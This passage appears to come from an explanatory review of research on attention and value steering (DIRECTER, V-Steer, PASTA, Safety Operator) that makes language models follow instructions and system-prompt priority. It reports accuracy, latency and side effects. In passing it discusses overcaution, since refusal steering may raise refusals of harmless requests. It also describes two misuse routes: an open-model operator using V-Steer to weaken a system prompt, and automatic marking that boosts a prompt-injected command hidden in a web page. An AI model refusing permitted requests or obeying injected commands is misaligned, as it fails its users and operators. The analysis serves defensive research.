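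| PASTA, tuned | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, tuned | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 78.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% |

PASTA and SpotLight improved the format but made the answers worse, while DIRECTER improved both. On the maths test, adding worked examples to the prompt did equally well. The comparison may also understate PASTA's performance, because Kang and Kim chose its attention heads using about ten examples per benchmark, far fewer than the original work used.

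The gains were smaller in most other models. On IFEval, DIRECTER raised Llama 3.2 1B's score by 0.3 points and the scores of three Qwen2.5 models by between 1.9 and 3.2 points. DIRECTER didn't seem to harm the writing. An AI judge rated text quality at 4.40 out of 5 with steering and 4.39 without, and ten human annotators found no difference on a sample of 50 prompts.

DIRECTER's main drawback is a delay before the answer begins. It has to rank the layers for every prompt, which raises the average wait for the first token from 0.03 to 1.16 seconds. Overall it generates about 16% fewer tokens per second, and the slowdown is greatest for short answers.

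Kang and Kim also applied DIRECTER to an instruction to refuse risky requests and answer all others normally. The score on 660 prompts rose from 59.9% to 63.3%. This score combines correct refusals and correct answers, so it could rise even if the model refused more harmless requests. On ordinary IFEval tasks, steering with the same refusal instruction raised accuracy from 69.1% to 72.9%, but those tasks don't seem dangerous, so they are unlikely to trigger unnecessary refusals.

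### Access and side effects

| | V-Steer | Safety Operator | DIRECTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Value vectors of two competing spans | The safety instruction's text or input vectors | Keys of one instruction |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen2.5 7B to 32B | Gemma 3 1B and 4B | Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 3B to 14B |
| Access needed | Model internals, once per prompt | White-box access while optimising the instruction | Model internals, throughout the answer |
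| Main side effect | Lower scores on some ordinary tasks | More refusals on some new request sets | Slow start to each answer |

A text suffix found with the Safety Operator can go in an ordinary prompt. Suffixes made of free vectors don't correspond to any text, so only someone who controls the model's input layer can use them.

V-Steer barely slows generation, taking 10.4 milliseconds per token compared with 10.3 without steering. Zeng and colleagues' version of attention steering took 24.7 milliseconds, though a version compatible with fast attention code could narrow the gap.

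V-Steer can reduce performance when instructions don't conflict. When the user's instructions agreed with the system prompt, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average IHEval score by only 2 points, but it lowered the model's scores on the two safety tasks by 7.5 and 8.6 points.

The studies also differ on which part of the model to edit. Kang and Kim found that scaling keys worked better than scaling values, whereas Zeng and colleagues got better results by editing values than by editing attention weights. This may be because the tasks differ: DIRECTER strengthens one instruction, while V-Steer also weakens a competing one. Neither study tested the other's method on its own benchmark, and none of the three studies tested a model released in 2026.

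### Who decides which text has priority

None of these methods determines which instruction deserves priority. With V-Steer, whoever runs the model marks one span as higher priority and another as lower. Zeng and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by putting two conflicting constraints in a user's message, one from a chief executive and one from an intern. When they marked the intern's as higher priority, Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the chief executive's constraint fell from 42% to 15%. Someone who controls an open model could use the same edit to weaken a system prompt.

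Marking the right words is also difficult. In the main tests, V-Steer was given the exact words in conflict, which the benchmarks identify. A simpler rule marks the whole system prompt as higher priority and the whole user message as lower priority. On the *Control Illusion* tests, this rule usually worked almost as well, although in one setting Llama 3.1 8B's compliance was 49% with the rule and 79% with exact marking.

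The simple rule of marking the whole user message as lower priority fails when the message also contains material the model needs. On IHEval tasks that involve processing a text, Qwen2.5 7B scored 38% without steering, 46% with exact marks and 15% with the whole message marked. The rule also cut Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU from 66.1% to 57.6%. Milder suppression limited that loss to about 2 points, but the model then followed the system prompt in 61% of conflicts instead of 83%.

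Software can look for the conflicting spans, but how well this works depends on the method. When Zeng and colleagues inferred the spans from attention patterns, compliance was 34% on a test where the simple rule gave 83%. Giving a language model one worked example and asking it to pick out the conflicting words nearly matched exact marking.

When Kang and Kim had Llama 3.1 8B find the instruction in each prompt on its own, DIRECTER still raised IFEval accuracy from 78.3% to 80.1%. In one failure, the user wanted a letter in lowercase asking a friend to vote, and the model marked the request to vote as the instruction but missed the lowercase rule.

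When they steered random tokens instead of the instruction, accuracy was 79.2%, slightly above the 77.5% without steering. They conclude that a partly wrong span is safe, but random words from an ordinary prompt are a mild test. A program that marks anything that looks like an instruction could boost a command that an attacker has hidden in a web page. DIRECTER's rejection rule could let such a command through because it checks only whether the next token is plausible. Marking text by its place in the chat template would avoid this error, but it would again suppress material that the model needs.
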